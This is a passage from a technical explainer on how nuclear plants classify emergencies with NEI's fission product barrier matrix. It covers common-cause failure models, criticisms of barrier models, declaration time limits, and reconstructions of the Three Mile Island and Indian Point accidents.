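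NEI does not count the brief steam releases expected after a reactor shuts down, when relief valves on the steam generators may open, or small releases through valve packing and similar parts. It does count a release through a safety valve that sticks open, and a long release that operators make on purpose, for example to cool the plant through the damaged steam generator or to drive a feedwater pump with its steam. Operators could stop a deliberate release by closing the valve, but doing so would interfere with cooling the reactor.

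The classification also doesn't depend on which procedure the crew is following. If a more urgent problem keeps operators from starting the procedure for a depressurizing steam generator, they still have to count the release.

Under Revision 7, a leak that requires only a standby pump no longer counts against either barrier. The third row, which combines such a leak with a steam release, therefore falls from a Site Area Emergency to no class in the matrix. A plant may still have to declare an emergency because of the dose.

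A broken steam line can release air from the containment. Suppose coolant has leaked into the containment and one steam generator's steam piping has two breaks, one inside the containment and one outside. Air from the containment can enter the pipe through the inside break and escape through the outside one. Under Revision 6, the Emergency Director can then judge the containment lost.

### Coolant leaks outside the containment

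A pipe carrying reactor coolant can also break outside the containment. The leak is a Potential Loss or Loss of the coolant system barrier, depending on its size, and a Loss of the containment barrier because coolant is escaping outside the building. The event is therefore a Site Area Emergency even though the fuel is undamaged.

The location of the leak also matters because emergency pumps can draw leaked water back into the reactor if it collects at the bottom of the containment. A bypass can eventually threaten the fuel as well, because it carries water outside the containment, where the pumps cannot recover it.

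If the cladding is sound, the leaking water may contain too little radioactive material to raise the radiation readings much. NEI therefore also tells operators to look for unexpected changes in temperature, pressure, flow and sump level outside the containment. It requires them to confirm that the water appearing outside is the water the reactor is losing. Without this check, a small, unrelated leak in another building could raise the emergency class.

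In a boiling water reactor, one growing leak can take the plant through three emergency classes. The plant is in an Alert when the temperature or radiation near the pipe exceeds the normal maximum. It moves to a Site Area Emergency when either exceeds the maximum safe value, because that also puts the containment in Loss. If operators can no longer keep the water above the fuel, the shared threshold adds a Loss of the coolant system and a Potential Loss of the cladding. With two barriers in Loss and the third in Potential Loss, the plant is in a General Emergency.

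### A long loss of electrical power

A loss of power threatens all three barriers from the start, rather than spreading from one barrier as a leak does, because pumps, valves and instruments throughout the plant need electricity.

After the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission simulated long power losses in boiling water reactors to decide whether plants needed further measures to protect the containment. One case used a reactor with a Mark I containment, modeled on Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and assumed that nobody added water from outside after the plant's own pump failed. The study gives times but not emergency classes, so the classes in the last column of the table come from applying Revision 6 to its results.

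| Hours after power loss | Event | Status or class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All alternating-current power fails | Site Area Emergency under category S after 15 minutes |
| 9.6 | The steam-driven pump stops injecting water | Coolant system Loss and cladding Potential Loss, once operators know they cannot restore the level |
| 12.0 | Water falls to the top of the fuel | Unchanged |
| 13.7 | The first cladding fails | Cladding Loss and containment Potential Loss, if not already declared; General Emergency |
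| 14.9 | Operators vent the containment | Containment Loss |
| 23.0 | Core debris breaks through the bottom of the reactor vessel | Unchanged |
| 27.1 | The seal at the top of the drywell leaks | Unchanged |
| 31.4 | Core debris melts through the drywell's steel liner | Unchanged |

Some statuses could change earlier. In the simulation, pump seals leaked 36 gallons a minute into the drywell from the beginning. This leak might raise drywell pressure enough to count as a Loss of the coolant system. The containment's pool might also become hot enough to count as a Potential Loss of the containment before the pump failed.

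The events show how one barrier's protection can depend on another's. The pump needed no alternating current because steam from the reactor drove it. It drew water from the pool in the containment, and as it ran, its exhaust steam and the steam from the relief valves heated that pool. The pump also relied on the pool water for cooling, and its assumed failure point in the model was a pool temperature of 230°F.

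The overheated fuel then put the containment at risk, because hydrogen from the hot cladding passed through the relief valves into the containment and raised its pressure. In a similar case, more than 500 kilograms of hydrogen had entered before operators opened the vent. In the case shown in the table, venting began only 1.2 hours after the first cladding failure.

Cladding failure and venting were further apart in the reactor with a Mark II containment, which has a larger chamber for absorbing steam. Cladding began to fail at 13.0 hours, but the vent did not open until 22.8 hours. Part of this delay comes from the assumed venting pressure. The main Mark II simulations used the Mark I limit of 60 pounds per square inch, although the corrected limit was 45, so a real plant would probably vent sooner. Even so, the time between failures with the same cause can differ greatly from one design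 to another.

In two versions of the Mark I case, a portable pump that did not need the plant's own power began adding water at 500 gallons per minute once the reactor vessel had failed. The drywell seal and liner then held for the full 72 hours of the simulation. Compared with the version without the pump, the cesium released fell from 1.9 percent of the core's inventory to 0.6 or 0.7 percent, and the iodine from 23 percent to about 8 percent. Most of this smaller release escaped through the vent before the pump started. In the matrix, all three versions are General Emergencies with every barrier lost.

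The separate trigger for power loss puts the plant in a Site Area Emergency almost 12 hours before the water reaches the top of the fuel. Revision 6 also has a General Emergency trigger for a prolonged loss of power. It can be met if operators judge that power is unlikely to return within the plant's coping time, the period for which the plant is designed to manage without it. NEI removed the coping time from this trigger in Revision 7. A plant using the new version may therefore remain in a Site Area Emergency longer, leaving local officials less time before the fuel fails.

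Backup equipment can share a cause of failure too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that earthquake damage to batteries, direct-current switchgear and emergency diesel generators contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage. A second diesel generator helps if the first fails to start, but an earthquake may disable both.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers can trace the effects of a power loss from one system to the next. Other shared causes, such as a technician making the same mistake on several valves, are harder to find in advance. Nuclear risk analysts use records of past failures to estimate how often such common-cause failures occur.

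The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed in the 1970s. It divides the failures of a component into independent failures and failures with a shared cause. Beta is the shared fraction. If each of three protective layers fails with probability *Q*, the model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them at once:

probability that all three fail ≈ beta × *Q* + ((1 − beta) × *Q*)³

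Suppose that each layer fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together once in a million demands (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001). If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared by all three, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 per demand. The probability that all three fail independently is 0.009 cubed, which is less than one in a million. All three layers therefore fail together about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often as they would if all failures were independent.

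| Share of failures with a common cause | Three layers all fail | Four layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A fourth layer makes the system a hundred times safer if failures are independent, but adds little if shared causes dominate. In that case, reducing the shared causes does more good than adding another layer with the same weakness. The same arithmetic applies to pumps, locks and AI safeguards, although the value of beta differs between them.

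The model is crude because a real shared cause might disable two layers out of three. According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, US nuclear risk assessments now mostly use two more detailed methods, the alpha factor model and the Multiple Greek Letter model. The alpha factor model has a separate fraction for each number of failed components:

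alpha(k) = failure events that disable exactly k components ÷ all failure events in the group

In one category of motor-driven pump failures, 1.07 percent of events disable two pumps. In a group of two, each such event counts as two pump failures, so about 2 percent of individual pump failures are shared, well below the tenth in the example. The figure depends heavily on the cause. Among failures from environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, 3.47 percent of events disable two pumps, which corresponds to a beta of about 7 percent.

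Common-cause failures have become much rarer in US plants. Ma and colleagues count 164 events from 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year, and 13 from 2017 to 2020, or about three a year. Events that disabled every component in a group fell from 25 to two over the same periods. The decline is good for safety but leaves analysts with little data, and Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method to produce meaningful estimates.

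These figures cannot provide a beta for the three fission product barriers because they describe groups of similar components, such as parallel pumps, while metal tubes and a concrete building have little in common. The barriers mainly depend on one another through heat, pressure and shared equipment. Similarly, if one faulty digital controller can disable several different systems, Ma and colleagues recommend modeling those connections explicitly instead of using a general common-cause fraction. The simulation of a long power loss models the connections between the barriers in this way.

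### Criticism of barrier models

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents no matter how many protections their designers add. In these systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the parts are so closely connected that trouble spreads before operators understand it. Perrow considered nuclear plants a leading example. He also argued that safety devices add more connections. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

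Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticizes the idea that accidents are chains of failed barriers. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents can result from interactions between parts that all work as designed, and that poor management can weaken many protections together. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the refrigeration, the gas scrubber and the flare tower all failed to provide protection. Cost cutting and neglected maintenance had affected the whole plant, so an analyst who treated the three systems as independent would have been wrong to think this combination extremely unlikely.

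Both criticisms apply to anyone who multiplies the failure rates of the three barriers to estimate the risk of a release. The matrix instead classifies an accident in progress, and its rules work whether the barriers failed for one reason or three. An unforeseen interaction still changes the class if it produces readings that cross the thresholds.

Defenders of the matrix can also point to its shared thresholds, which account for the most important known interactions between barriers, and to the separate triggers used alongside it. Loss of power, which can cause several barriers to fail, has its own trigger that applies before any has failed. Dose assessments cover releases whose severity the barrier count understates, such as a release through a broken steam generator tube during an iodine spike.

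Shared thresholds work well for anticipated interactions, but less well for the unexpected combinations that concern Perrow, because somebody must recognize a connection before writing a threshold for it. Until a reading changes, three barriers that all depend on one failing support system look the same in the matrix as three barriers with separate support. Only a trigger outside the matrix or the Emergency Director's judgment can distinguish them.

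The instruments may also fail for the same reason as the barriers. A plant that loses its batteries as well as its alternating current can lose both the equipment that cools the fuel and the readings that would reveal the damage. The guidance sets a fixed rule for boiling water reactors when the water level is unknown, but leaves other missing readings to the Emergency Director's judgment. Dose assessment may rely on radiation monitors and weather instruments that also need power, so it is not a fully independent check.

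The scheme largely does not cover Leveson's point about management. Years of poor maintenance could weaken valves, pumps and sensors across a plant without meeting any barrier threshold. Inspections and tests have to find that kind of shared weakness before an accident, because the matrix can show it only after something has started to fail.

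## Making and revising the classification during an accident

Control room operators are usually the first to classify an accident, while they are also trying to bring it under control. NEI expects them to have little help and perhaps other critical tasks. The authority to declare an emergency can later move to a support center, where the Emergency Director has more time and usually advisers from the operating staff. Control room staff will probably still notice changes first, and they can recommend a new class.

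### From a reading to a declaration

The work has six steps:

1. Operators notice an alarm or a reading, or receive a report from someone else.
2. They check that it is valid.
3. They compare it with the thresholds and update the status of each barrier.
4. They find the class for that combination of statuses and check whether any trigger outside the matrix gives a higher one.
5. The Emergency Director declares the highest class that applies.
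6. Staff keep watching the barriers and repeat the process when something changes.

Operators can check a reading by testing the instrument channel, comparing it with related instruments or sending someone to look. NEI calls an indication valid when there is "no doubt" that the instrument works, the condition exists or the report is accurate. That standard is hard to meet in a few minutes, and NEI says the checking must still allow a timely declaration. Planned work, such as a test, that crosses a threshold is not an emergency if it goes as planned and stays within the plant's license.

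Under stress, operators may forget to classify the event. NEI suggests putting a reminder in the plant's procedures, for example at the start of the coolant leak procedure. It advises against writing the triggers into every procedure, because keeping all the copies up to date would take too much work.

Meeting several separate triggers for the same class does not raise the class. If one reactor at a site has lost its cladding and its neighbor has lost its coolant system, each loss is an Alert, and the site's correct class is still Alert. Both losses in the same reactor would be a Site Area Emergency.

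### The 15-minute limit

According to the NRC's *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), agency staff set out the 15-minute limit in 1995, after some plants had failed to declare an actual emergency and others had shown little urgency. The staff judged that 15 minutes was a reasonable time to assess and classify an event, and that the delay would have little effect on the response. The limit became part of a federal regulation in November 2011.

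The 15 minutes begin when an alarm, reading or report first becomes available to someone qualified to compare it with the plant's triggers. If a chemist or security guard who only reports problems notices one, the 15 minutes begin when the report reaches a qualified operator. They include time spent checking the reading and passing information to a support center.

For results that need an analysis, such as a coolant sample or a dose calculation, the clock starts instead when the result is available. A slow laboratory could therefore delay a declaration by hours without breaking the time limit. To try to prevent this, the NRC expects plants to do these analyses with "a reasonable sense of urgency" and to have people with the necessary skills on every shift.

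The regulation also requires staff to declare the emergency promptly once they know its class. A director who identifies a Site Area Emergency after four minutes has to declare it at the next opportunity and cannot spend the remaining 11 minutes trying to fix the problem. During the rulemaking, some commenters asked for a looser limit for Unusual Events. The NRC refused, because nobody knows that an event belongs in the lowest class until staff finish classifying it.

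Plants must have the capability to declare within 15 minutes, which leaves some room for delay in a real accident. The NRC may accept a later declaration if it meets all of these conditions:

- The delay had no significant effect on measures to protect the public.
- Staff were doing something else that safety immediately required, and delaying the declaration was the smaller risk.
- The plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause.
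- State and local authorities could still take protective action.

After the declaration, federal rules allow up to another 15 minutes to notify those authorities, so they may first hear of an emergency half an hour after the first reading.

### Durations written into thresholds

Some thresholds require a condition to last for a set time, often also 15 minutes, which runs at the same time as the limit for declaring. In the NRC's example, the trigger is a fire still burning 15 minutes after detection. If the alarm sounds at 10:00 and the fire is still burning at 10:15, the director declares at the next opportunity and does not get a second period until 10:30.

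A director who uses the full 15 minutes allowed for declaring an emergency can leave local officials without an intermediate warning. Suppose a pressurized water reactor is in an Alert because its coolant system barrier is lost, and the temperature above the core reaches 1,200°F at 10:20. The plant now meets the conditions for a Site Area Emergency, which the director has until 10:35 to declare. If the procedure for restoring core cooling has not worked by 10:35, the plant enters a General Emergency. A director who had not yet declared the Site Area Emergency would then go straight from an Alert to a General Emergency.

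NEI tells directors not to wait out a specified duration if the condition will probably last longer, because waiting would add no useful information and would use up time that officials need. The NRC is less strict. If a fire brigade reports five minutes into a 15-minute duration that it cannot put the fire out, the agency encourages an immediate declaration but says the regulation does not require one.

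NEI extends this advice to thresholds without a duration. If the director judges that the plant is about to meet one, the director should declare the same class as if the plant had already met it. This matters most at the higher classes, where the public may need protection. When staff detect a radioactive release and do not know when it began, they assume it has already lasted the required time.

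### Short-lived conditions

Under Revision 6, the plant declares an emergency for an earthquake even though the earthquake is over before anyone can classify it. The plant also declares one if the automatic shutdown system fails and an operator then shuts the reactor down by hand, because the successful response does not cancel the failure.

No declaration is necessary if a reading briefly crosses a barrier threshold during a normal response and the equipment and operators are doing what they should. A declaration is also unnecessary if the plant meets a threshold only briefly and an operator corrects the condition before the director declares.

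NEI illustrates this with a pressurized water reactor that fails to shut down automatically and whose steam generator feed pumps do not start. The loss of cooling through the steam generators is a Site Area Emergency. If an operator starts the pumps by hand and restores cooling before the declaration, the director classifies only the failed shutdown.

As a result, two plants with identical accidents can declare different classes. A director who finishes the assessment in three minutes declares a Site Area Emergency, while one who is still working when the pumps start at minute five does not. NEI accepts this because it wants the state of the plant to justify any protective action for the public. It stresses that directors may not deliberately delay to give operators time for a repair, although an inspector could find it hard to tell such a delay from a careful assessment.

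If staff discover an emergency only after it has ended, they do not declare it, but they report it to the NRC within an hour of discovering it and also inform state and local agencies. NEI removed the separate section on short-lived events from Revision 7 because users found it potentially confusing, and moved its main points into the guidance on brief conditions.

### When staff cannot monitor a barrier

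If instruments fail, staff may be unable to tell whether a barrier is damaged. NEI advises the director to consider declaring the barrier potentially lost but does not require it, because an instrument can fail in an undamaged plant. The effect of this decision on the classification depends on the condition of the other two barriers.

| Barrier that staff cannot monitor | Known state of the other barriers | Class if the director counts it as intact | Class if the director counts it as potentially lost |
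|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Both intact | No class | No class |
| Cladding | Both intact | No class | Alert |
| Containment | Coolant system lost, cladding intact | Alert | Site Area Emergency |
| Containment | Both lost | Site Area Emergency | General Emergency |

In the last row, the director's judgment about one missing reading determines whether the public is told to evacuate or shelter. Counting the containment as potentially lost is the safer choice, since severe fuel damage already makes it uncertain whether the containment will hold. If staff cannot monitor any of the three barriers and count each as a Potential Loss, the result is a Site Area Emergency. A higher class would need another trigger or a judgment that barriers have actually failed.

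Revision 6 is more specific for cold reactors, which the matrix does not cover. If staff cannot monitor the water level for 30 minutes, they declare a Site Area Emergency only if there is other evidence that the core is uncovered, such as high radiation, water collecting in a sump or, in a pressurized water reactor, erratic readings from the neutron detectors. NEI says the half hour gives staff time to compare these signs and allow for instrument errors. The matrix has no similar list for a barrier that staff cannot monitor.

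### Dose projections and control room evacuations

During a release, staff estimate doses while they track the barriers. NEI sets thresholds for thyroid dose as well as whole-body dose. A projected thyroid dose of more than 5,000 millirem at or beyond the site boundary is a General Emergency. The plant declares a General Emergency if the projected dose meets a threshold for one, even if the barriers indicate only a Site Area Emergency. A low dose projection does not cancel a General Emergency declared because of the barriers.

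The quickest source of dose information is a radiation monitor on a vent or stack. Engineers calculate its threshold in advance from assumed weather and an assumed mix of radioactive materials. To count, the reading has to stay above the threshold for 15 minutes. If operators close the release path and the flow past the monitor stops, the reading no longer counts.

A dose assessment using the actual weather takes longer, but it replaces the preset values once it is available. Revision 7 explains that this is because the actual dose can be higher or lower than engineers assumed when they set the threshold. Survey teams outside the plant can also establish a General Emergency directly, for instance by measuring more than 1,000 milliroentgens an hour at the site boundary and expecting that rate to last an hour.

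Evacuating the control room also has its own triggers. Fire or smoke may force operators to run the plant from other locations, where they usually have fewer displays. In Revision 7, NEI moved these triggers from the hazards category to the two system malfunction categories. In a cold reactor, transferring control triggers an Alert, and a later challenge to core cooling triggers a Site Area Emergency. The matrix also applies to a hot reactor, so barrier status can raise the class after an evacuation. For example, Potential Losses of the cladding and the coolant system would raise an Alert to a Site Area Emergency.

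### Check boxes, flow charts and scores

Each plant chooses its own aid for determining the emergency class from the state of the barriers. NEI accepts several forms, but every one must cover all the threshold combinations and give the same class as NEI's own diagram.

A check-box matrix lists the thresholds under each barrier, so operators can mark a reading and see the status of all three barriers on one sheet, but they still have to apply the counting rules themselves. A flow chart builds those rules into its steps. In NEI's diagram, if all three barriers are affected, the user checks whether at least two are lost. If so, the event is a General Emergency; otherwise, it is a Site Area Emergency.

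A points score replaces the questions with addition, but plants with the same total can differ in ways that matter. Under the illustrative score described earlier, a plant that has lost its cladding and its coolant system has 10 points, and so does a plant with all three barriers in Potential Loss. Both are in a Site Area Emergency, but the first is one change in barrier status away from a General Emergency and the second is two away.

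A simpler scoring system can give the wrong class. If every Potential Loss counted 1 point and every Loss 2, losing only the cladding would score the same as a Potential Loss of two barriers, although the first should be an Alert and the second a Site Area Emergency. Developers can find such errors by working through all 27 combinations of barrier states.

Many plants also need a display for the rest of the scheme. NEI allows a wallboard if it includes the triggers, the operating modes they apply to and any notes. The longer explanations can be in a separate document nearby. A plant may use one board for a hot reactor and another for a cold one. It may also list the General Emergency first, so that users can stop at the first class that applies.

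### Rules for instruments

A threshold is useful only if the instrument can measure it. NEI tells developers to keep each value within the instrument's calibrated range and to look for automatic functions that could distort a reading. Some radiation monitors, for example, purge themselves at a certain level, after which the reading may be invalid.

Developers should also avoid "off-scale high" and "off-scale low" as triggers, because a reading at the end of the scale may mean an extreme condition or a broken instrument, and operators may not be able to tell which.

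For some radiation monitors, the calculated threshold is above the range they can read accurately. NEI suggests setting the trigger at 90 to 95 percent of the highest accurate reading, but lets developers leave the monitor out if the calculated threshold is more than about 110 percent of that reading. If a monitor is accurate up to 1,000 units, a calculated threshold of 1,050 could become a trigger at 900 or 950. Operators would declare slightly early, which is better than waiting for a number the monitor cannot reliably show. If the calculated threshold were 1,200, the plant could leave the monitor out and look for another sign.

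The instruments do not have to meet the standards for safety equipment or have emergency power. This lets plants use many more of them, but some may fail in the power losses that make classification most urgent. NEI asks only that developers try to choose reliable instruments that the plant routinely maintains. Revision 7 has more detailed rules, partly in response to inspection findings, and a new section on the instruments that support dose projections.

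NEI also replaced a trigger that many plants could not measure. For cold pressurized water reactors, Revision 6 used the water level in a pipe that supplies the cooling pumps. Temporary level instruments often lacked the necessary range or became unreliable near the bottom of their range. Revision 7 instead uses a loss of cooling flow that is caused by falling water inventory and lasts more than 30 minutes. Operators can readily see this in the control room.

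### Raising, lowering and ending the class

Staff raise the class as soon as a higher one applies, and they can skip levels. The reactor's operating mode when the event began determines which triggers apply. If an accident starts in a cold reactor and the coolant then heats past 200°F, staff keep using the cold-reactor triggers for that accident. They use the matrix only for a new, unrelated event that begins while the reactor is hot.

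A plant can lower its emergency class only after the condition behind the highest class has ended and the plant has met its own requirements for downgrading. A reading that drops back below its threshold is not enough. In Revision 6, NEI recommended that plants lower or end an Alert, or a Site Area Emergency without long-term damage. After a General Emergency, or a Site Area Emergency with long-term damage, they should end the emergency and enter recovery without stepping down through the lower classes. Broken cladding helps explain the difference, because it stays broken even after operators cool the core to well below 1,200°F. A count of damaged barriers could therefore keep the plant in an emergency class long after the danger had passed. NEI dropped the table with these recommendations from Revision 7 after feedback that it was not useful.

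### An open question about Revision 7

Even a preset trigger can leave room for dispute. In June 2026, for example, Young asked for steam flow to be added to the trigger for a boiling water reactor that will not shut down. The trigger's guidance note currently mentions only the water level.

He argues that this would not change how any event is classified, so plants could treat it as a "difference", meaning a change that preserves the meaning of the approved guidance. His argument holds if the trigger's purpose, detecting inadequate core cooling, takes priority over the wording of the note. The note, read literally, covers a reactor with too little water but enough steam flow, and the proposed version does not. The June draft lists the NRC's response as "TBD".

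## Three past accidents classified with the matrix

The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Indian Point in 2000 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 all happened before Revision 6. The classes given here are reconstructions that apply Revisions 6 and 7 to the official chronologies. They benefit from hindsight, because an analyst knows which readings mattered, and the operators had to work that out while facing dozens of alarms at once. Some readings also come from studies made years later, so it matters which ones the staff had at the time.

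### Three Mile Island Unit 2

The main chronology comes from *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of John Kemeny's presidential commission. Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the coolant system rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut down. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it meant only that the signal holding the valve open had stopped.

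As coolant escaped, the pressure fell, and after two minutes emergency core cooling started automatically. But the pressurizer level was rising, and operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from another to less than 100 gallons a minute. By about 4:06, the coolant had begun to boil. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level stayed high while the system emptied.

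For more than an hour, four large pumps cooled the core by pushing a mixture of water and steam through it. The steam made the pumps vibrate, so operators stopped two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The steam and water then separated, and around 6:00 the water fell below the top of the fuel. At 6:22, a supervisor who had come in for the next shift had the block valve closed. This is a second valve on the same pipe, and closing it stopped the leak. By then about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the total, had escaped at an average of roughly 230 gallons a minute.

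The table shows when the plant would have met the conditions for each class, after which a director would have had up to 15 minutes to declare it. Where two classes appear, the first applies if the leak counts as "unisolable" and the second if it does not. The barrier column is based on the leak being unisolable.

| Time | Reading or event | Did staff have it? | Barriers affected | Revision 6 | Revision 7 | Actually declared |
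|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Relief valve sticks open | No, the panel light misled them | None | No class | No class | Nothing |
| 4:02 | Emergency core cooling starts | Yes | Coolant system Loss (Potential Loss in Revision 7) | Alert / no class | Alert / no class | Nothing |
| 4:06 | Coolant reaches its boiling point | They had pressure and temperature, but no display of subcooling | Coolant system Loss | Alert / no class | Alert | Nothing |
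| About 6:15 | Steam above the core passes 700°F | Only by asking the computer | Coolant system Loss, cladding Potential Loss | Site Area Emergency / Alert | Site Area Emergency | Nothing |
| About 6:30 | Steam above the core passes 1,200°F | No, the computer printed question marks above 700°F | Coolant system and cladding Loss | Site Area Emergency / Alert | Site Area Emergency | Nothing |
| About 6:45 | Core cooling still not restored after 15 minutes | No, this follows from the row above | Containment Potential Loss added | General Emergency / Site Area Emergency | General Emergency | Nothing |
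| About 6:55 | Radiation alarms in several parts of the plant | Yes | Unchanged | General Emergency | General Emergency | Site emergency |
| 7:24 | Monitor in the containment dome has reached its alarm level | Yes | Unchanged | General Emergency | General Emergency | General emergency |
| 1:50 p.m. | Hydrogen burns in the containment | They saw a pressure spike but did not recognize a burn | Unchanged | General Emergency | General Emergency | General emergency still in force |

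The times for 700°F and 1,200°F are estimated from later studies of how the core heated up, and could be off by 10 minutes or more. The plant's emergency plan predated the four modern classes. Its "site emergency" and "general emergency" resembled the top two modern classes but had their own criteria.

The table leaves out the loss of emergency feedwater. Closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators until an operator noticed and opened them eight minutes into the accident. The lack of cooling could have put both the cladding and the coolant system into Potential Loss, which is a Site Area Emergency. The crew restored the water within 15 minutes, so a director who had not yet declared a Site Area Emergency would not have had to.

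### Could the leak be isolated?

Under Revision 6, the coolant system is in Loss if an "unisolable" leak requires emergency core cooling. The industry usually calls a line unisolable if staff cannot close it off either remotely or by hand. The leak at Three Mile Island could be isolated, because the block valve worked and its switch was in the control room. Read strictly, the threshold would not have been met at any point in the two hours and 20 minutes in which the plant lost a third of its coolant.

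The qualification is sensible because there is little reason to alert the authorities if an operator has stopped a leak by closing the valve behind the leaking one. A relief valve that sticks open counts as a leak, but the director still has to decide whether the crew can isolate it.

This leak can reasonably be treated as unisolable while it lasted, because the operators could not close off a leak they did not know about, and coolant was leaving the system whether or not the block valve could have stopped it. For large steam and water lines in boiling water reactors, NEI uses a more practical test, which is whether operators can promptly isolate the line from the control room. Applied here, the 15-minute limit that its 2022 draft sets for such lines would have produced an Alert by about 4:17. Neither revision sets such a limit for leaks from pressurized water reactors.

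The leak might have qualified as an Unusual Event under Category S. But NEI's example in that category is a relief valve that sticks open on a line the crew cannot isolate, so the same question arises.

Revision 7 avoids the problem for Loss, because its subcooling threshold does not depend on whether a valve could stop the leak. At about 4:06, the pressure was near 1,350 pounds per square inch and the coolant was at about 582°F, roughly the boiling point at that pressure. The coolant system would have been in Loss, and the plant in an Alert, almost two hours before the water fell below the top of the fuel.

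NEI moved the old wording about an unisolable leak to Potential Loss instead of deleting it, so the problem remains there. At Three Mile Island, this would have mattered for only about four minutes. In a slower leak that emergency pumps could keep up with, the coolant might never lose its subcooling, and the whole classification could depend on the old wording.

An early Alert might also have helped to stop the accident, because it would have brought in people who were new to the problem, like the person who ordered the block valve closed. US plants generally plan to have extra staff in place within 60 to 90 minutes of an Alert. If one had been declared at 4:20, they could have arrived before 6:00, although nobody can know whether they would have suspected the valve.

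### What the operators could have read

An operator in 1979 would have had to read the pressure and temperature from separate gauges and look up the boiling point to use the subcooling threshold. The crew had both readings but concentrated on the pressurizer level. The pipe behind the relief valve was also hotter than 200°F, which their procedure listed as a sign of an open valve. They discounted this evidence because the valve had already been leaking slightly for some time.

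The temperature sensors above the core gave the clearest evidence of damage, but the plant's computer printed question marks for any reading above 700°F. By coincidence, NEI suggests the same temperature as the threshold for Potential Loss of the cladding. A director who understood the question marks could have declared the cladding potentially lost, but could not have told from the printout when the temperature passed 1,200°F, the threshold for Loss.

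Later that morning, technicians measured the sensors' signals directly. Some readings were above 2,000°F and others only about 200°F. The engineer in charge thought the range was too wide to be believable and gave the high readings little weight. Under today's rules, if a plant's threshold is five readings above 1,200°F, five such readings meet it even if others are low. Wide differences would also be expected if only part of the core were uncovered.

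Revision 7's new threshold for hot-leg water level would probably have failed at Three Mile Island Unit 2, even though NEI added it for Babcock & Wilcox reactors like that one. The plant had no instrument for that level in 1979. Even with one, the threshold would not have applied, because the crew had throttled the injection but not stopped it.

Under Revision 6, the rising containment radiation would have put the coolant system into Loss even on the strict reading of "unisolable", probably by the time of the alarms shortly before 7:00. Revision 7's version would not have applied, because the pressurizer level was not falling.

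The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the accident brought sweeping changes to emergency planning, operator training and the design of controls for human use. Among other things, plants had to add subcooling displays, direct indications of relief valve position and higher-range containment radiation monitors. Operators using the matrix today therefore have most of the readings that this crew lacked.

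### The containment and the hydrogen burn

The containment at Three Mile Island probably never met a threshold for Loss, although radioactive gas did escape. The system that draws off reactor coolant for cleaning carried contaminated water to the auxiliary building, where most of the gas leaked from the system's tanks and pipes. This release does not meet the threshold for a coolant leak outside the containment in either revision, because the leak that affected the coolant system's status was through the relief valve, inside the containment.

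Early in the accident, automatic pumps also moved as much as 8,000 gallons of leaked water from the containment's sump to the auxiliary building. The containment did not isolate automatically until about 7:56, when its pressure reached 4 pounds per square inch. A director could have judged the containment lost because of either path, but the preset thresholds do not require that judgment.

The distinction does not change the emergency class, because the failure to restore core cooling had already put the containment into Potential Loss and the plant into a General Emergency. The release itself would be classified under category A.

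At 1:50 p.m., hydrogen from the overheated cladding burned in the containment, and the pressure briefly reached about 28 pounds per square inch. The sprays started automatically, and operators stopped them a few minutes later. Some people heard a thud, and some of those who saw the pressure spike on the recorder thought an electrical fault had caused it. Engineers did not realize that hydrogen had burned until the following night.

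Comparing the separate instruments makes the fault explanation much less likely. The *Data Integrity Review of Three Mile Island Unit 2 Hydrogen Burn Data* reproduces alarm printouts from two sets of building pressure switches, one at 4 pounds per square inch and one at 28, as well as strip charts and steam generator pressures.

The burn would not have added to the barrier count. Its peak pressure was less than half the building's design pressure of 60 pounds per square inch, and the sprays worked. The hydrogen threshold applies to the mixture present before the burn, when staff had no measurement of hydrogen in the building. By the time of the burn, the reconstructed General Emergency would already have been in force for seven hours.

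That General Emergency would have come about 40 minutes before the real one, or about 25 minutes if the director had used the full time allowed. Under modern plans, the plant would also have recommended protective measures for the public as soon as it declared the emergency. In 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania waited until March 30 to advise pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. According to the NRC, the small releases had no detectable health effects, so an evacuation on the first morning would have protected people from very little. It would still have been a reasonable precaution, because the core was badly damaged and nobody knew whether the containment building would hold.

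### Indian Point Unit 2

On the evening of February 15, 2000, a steam generator tube failed at Indian Point Unit 2 in New York State, a pressurized water reactor running at nearly full power. According to the NRC's inspection team, the leak began at about 146 gallons a minute. Radiation alarms alerted the crew at 7:17 p.m. They declared an Alert at 7:29 and shut the reactor down by hand a minute later. At about 8:30 they isolated the damaged steam generator, then cooled the plant with the other three.

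Under Revision 6, the matrix also gives an Alert. The leak required a second charging pump, because one could add only about 100 gallons a minute. Needing a second pump is a Potential Loss of the coolant system. NEI's optional leak-rate threshold of 50 gallons a minute gives the same result. The fuel was sound, and there was no large, sustained release of steam from the damaged generator to the air, so the other two barriers remained intact.

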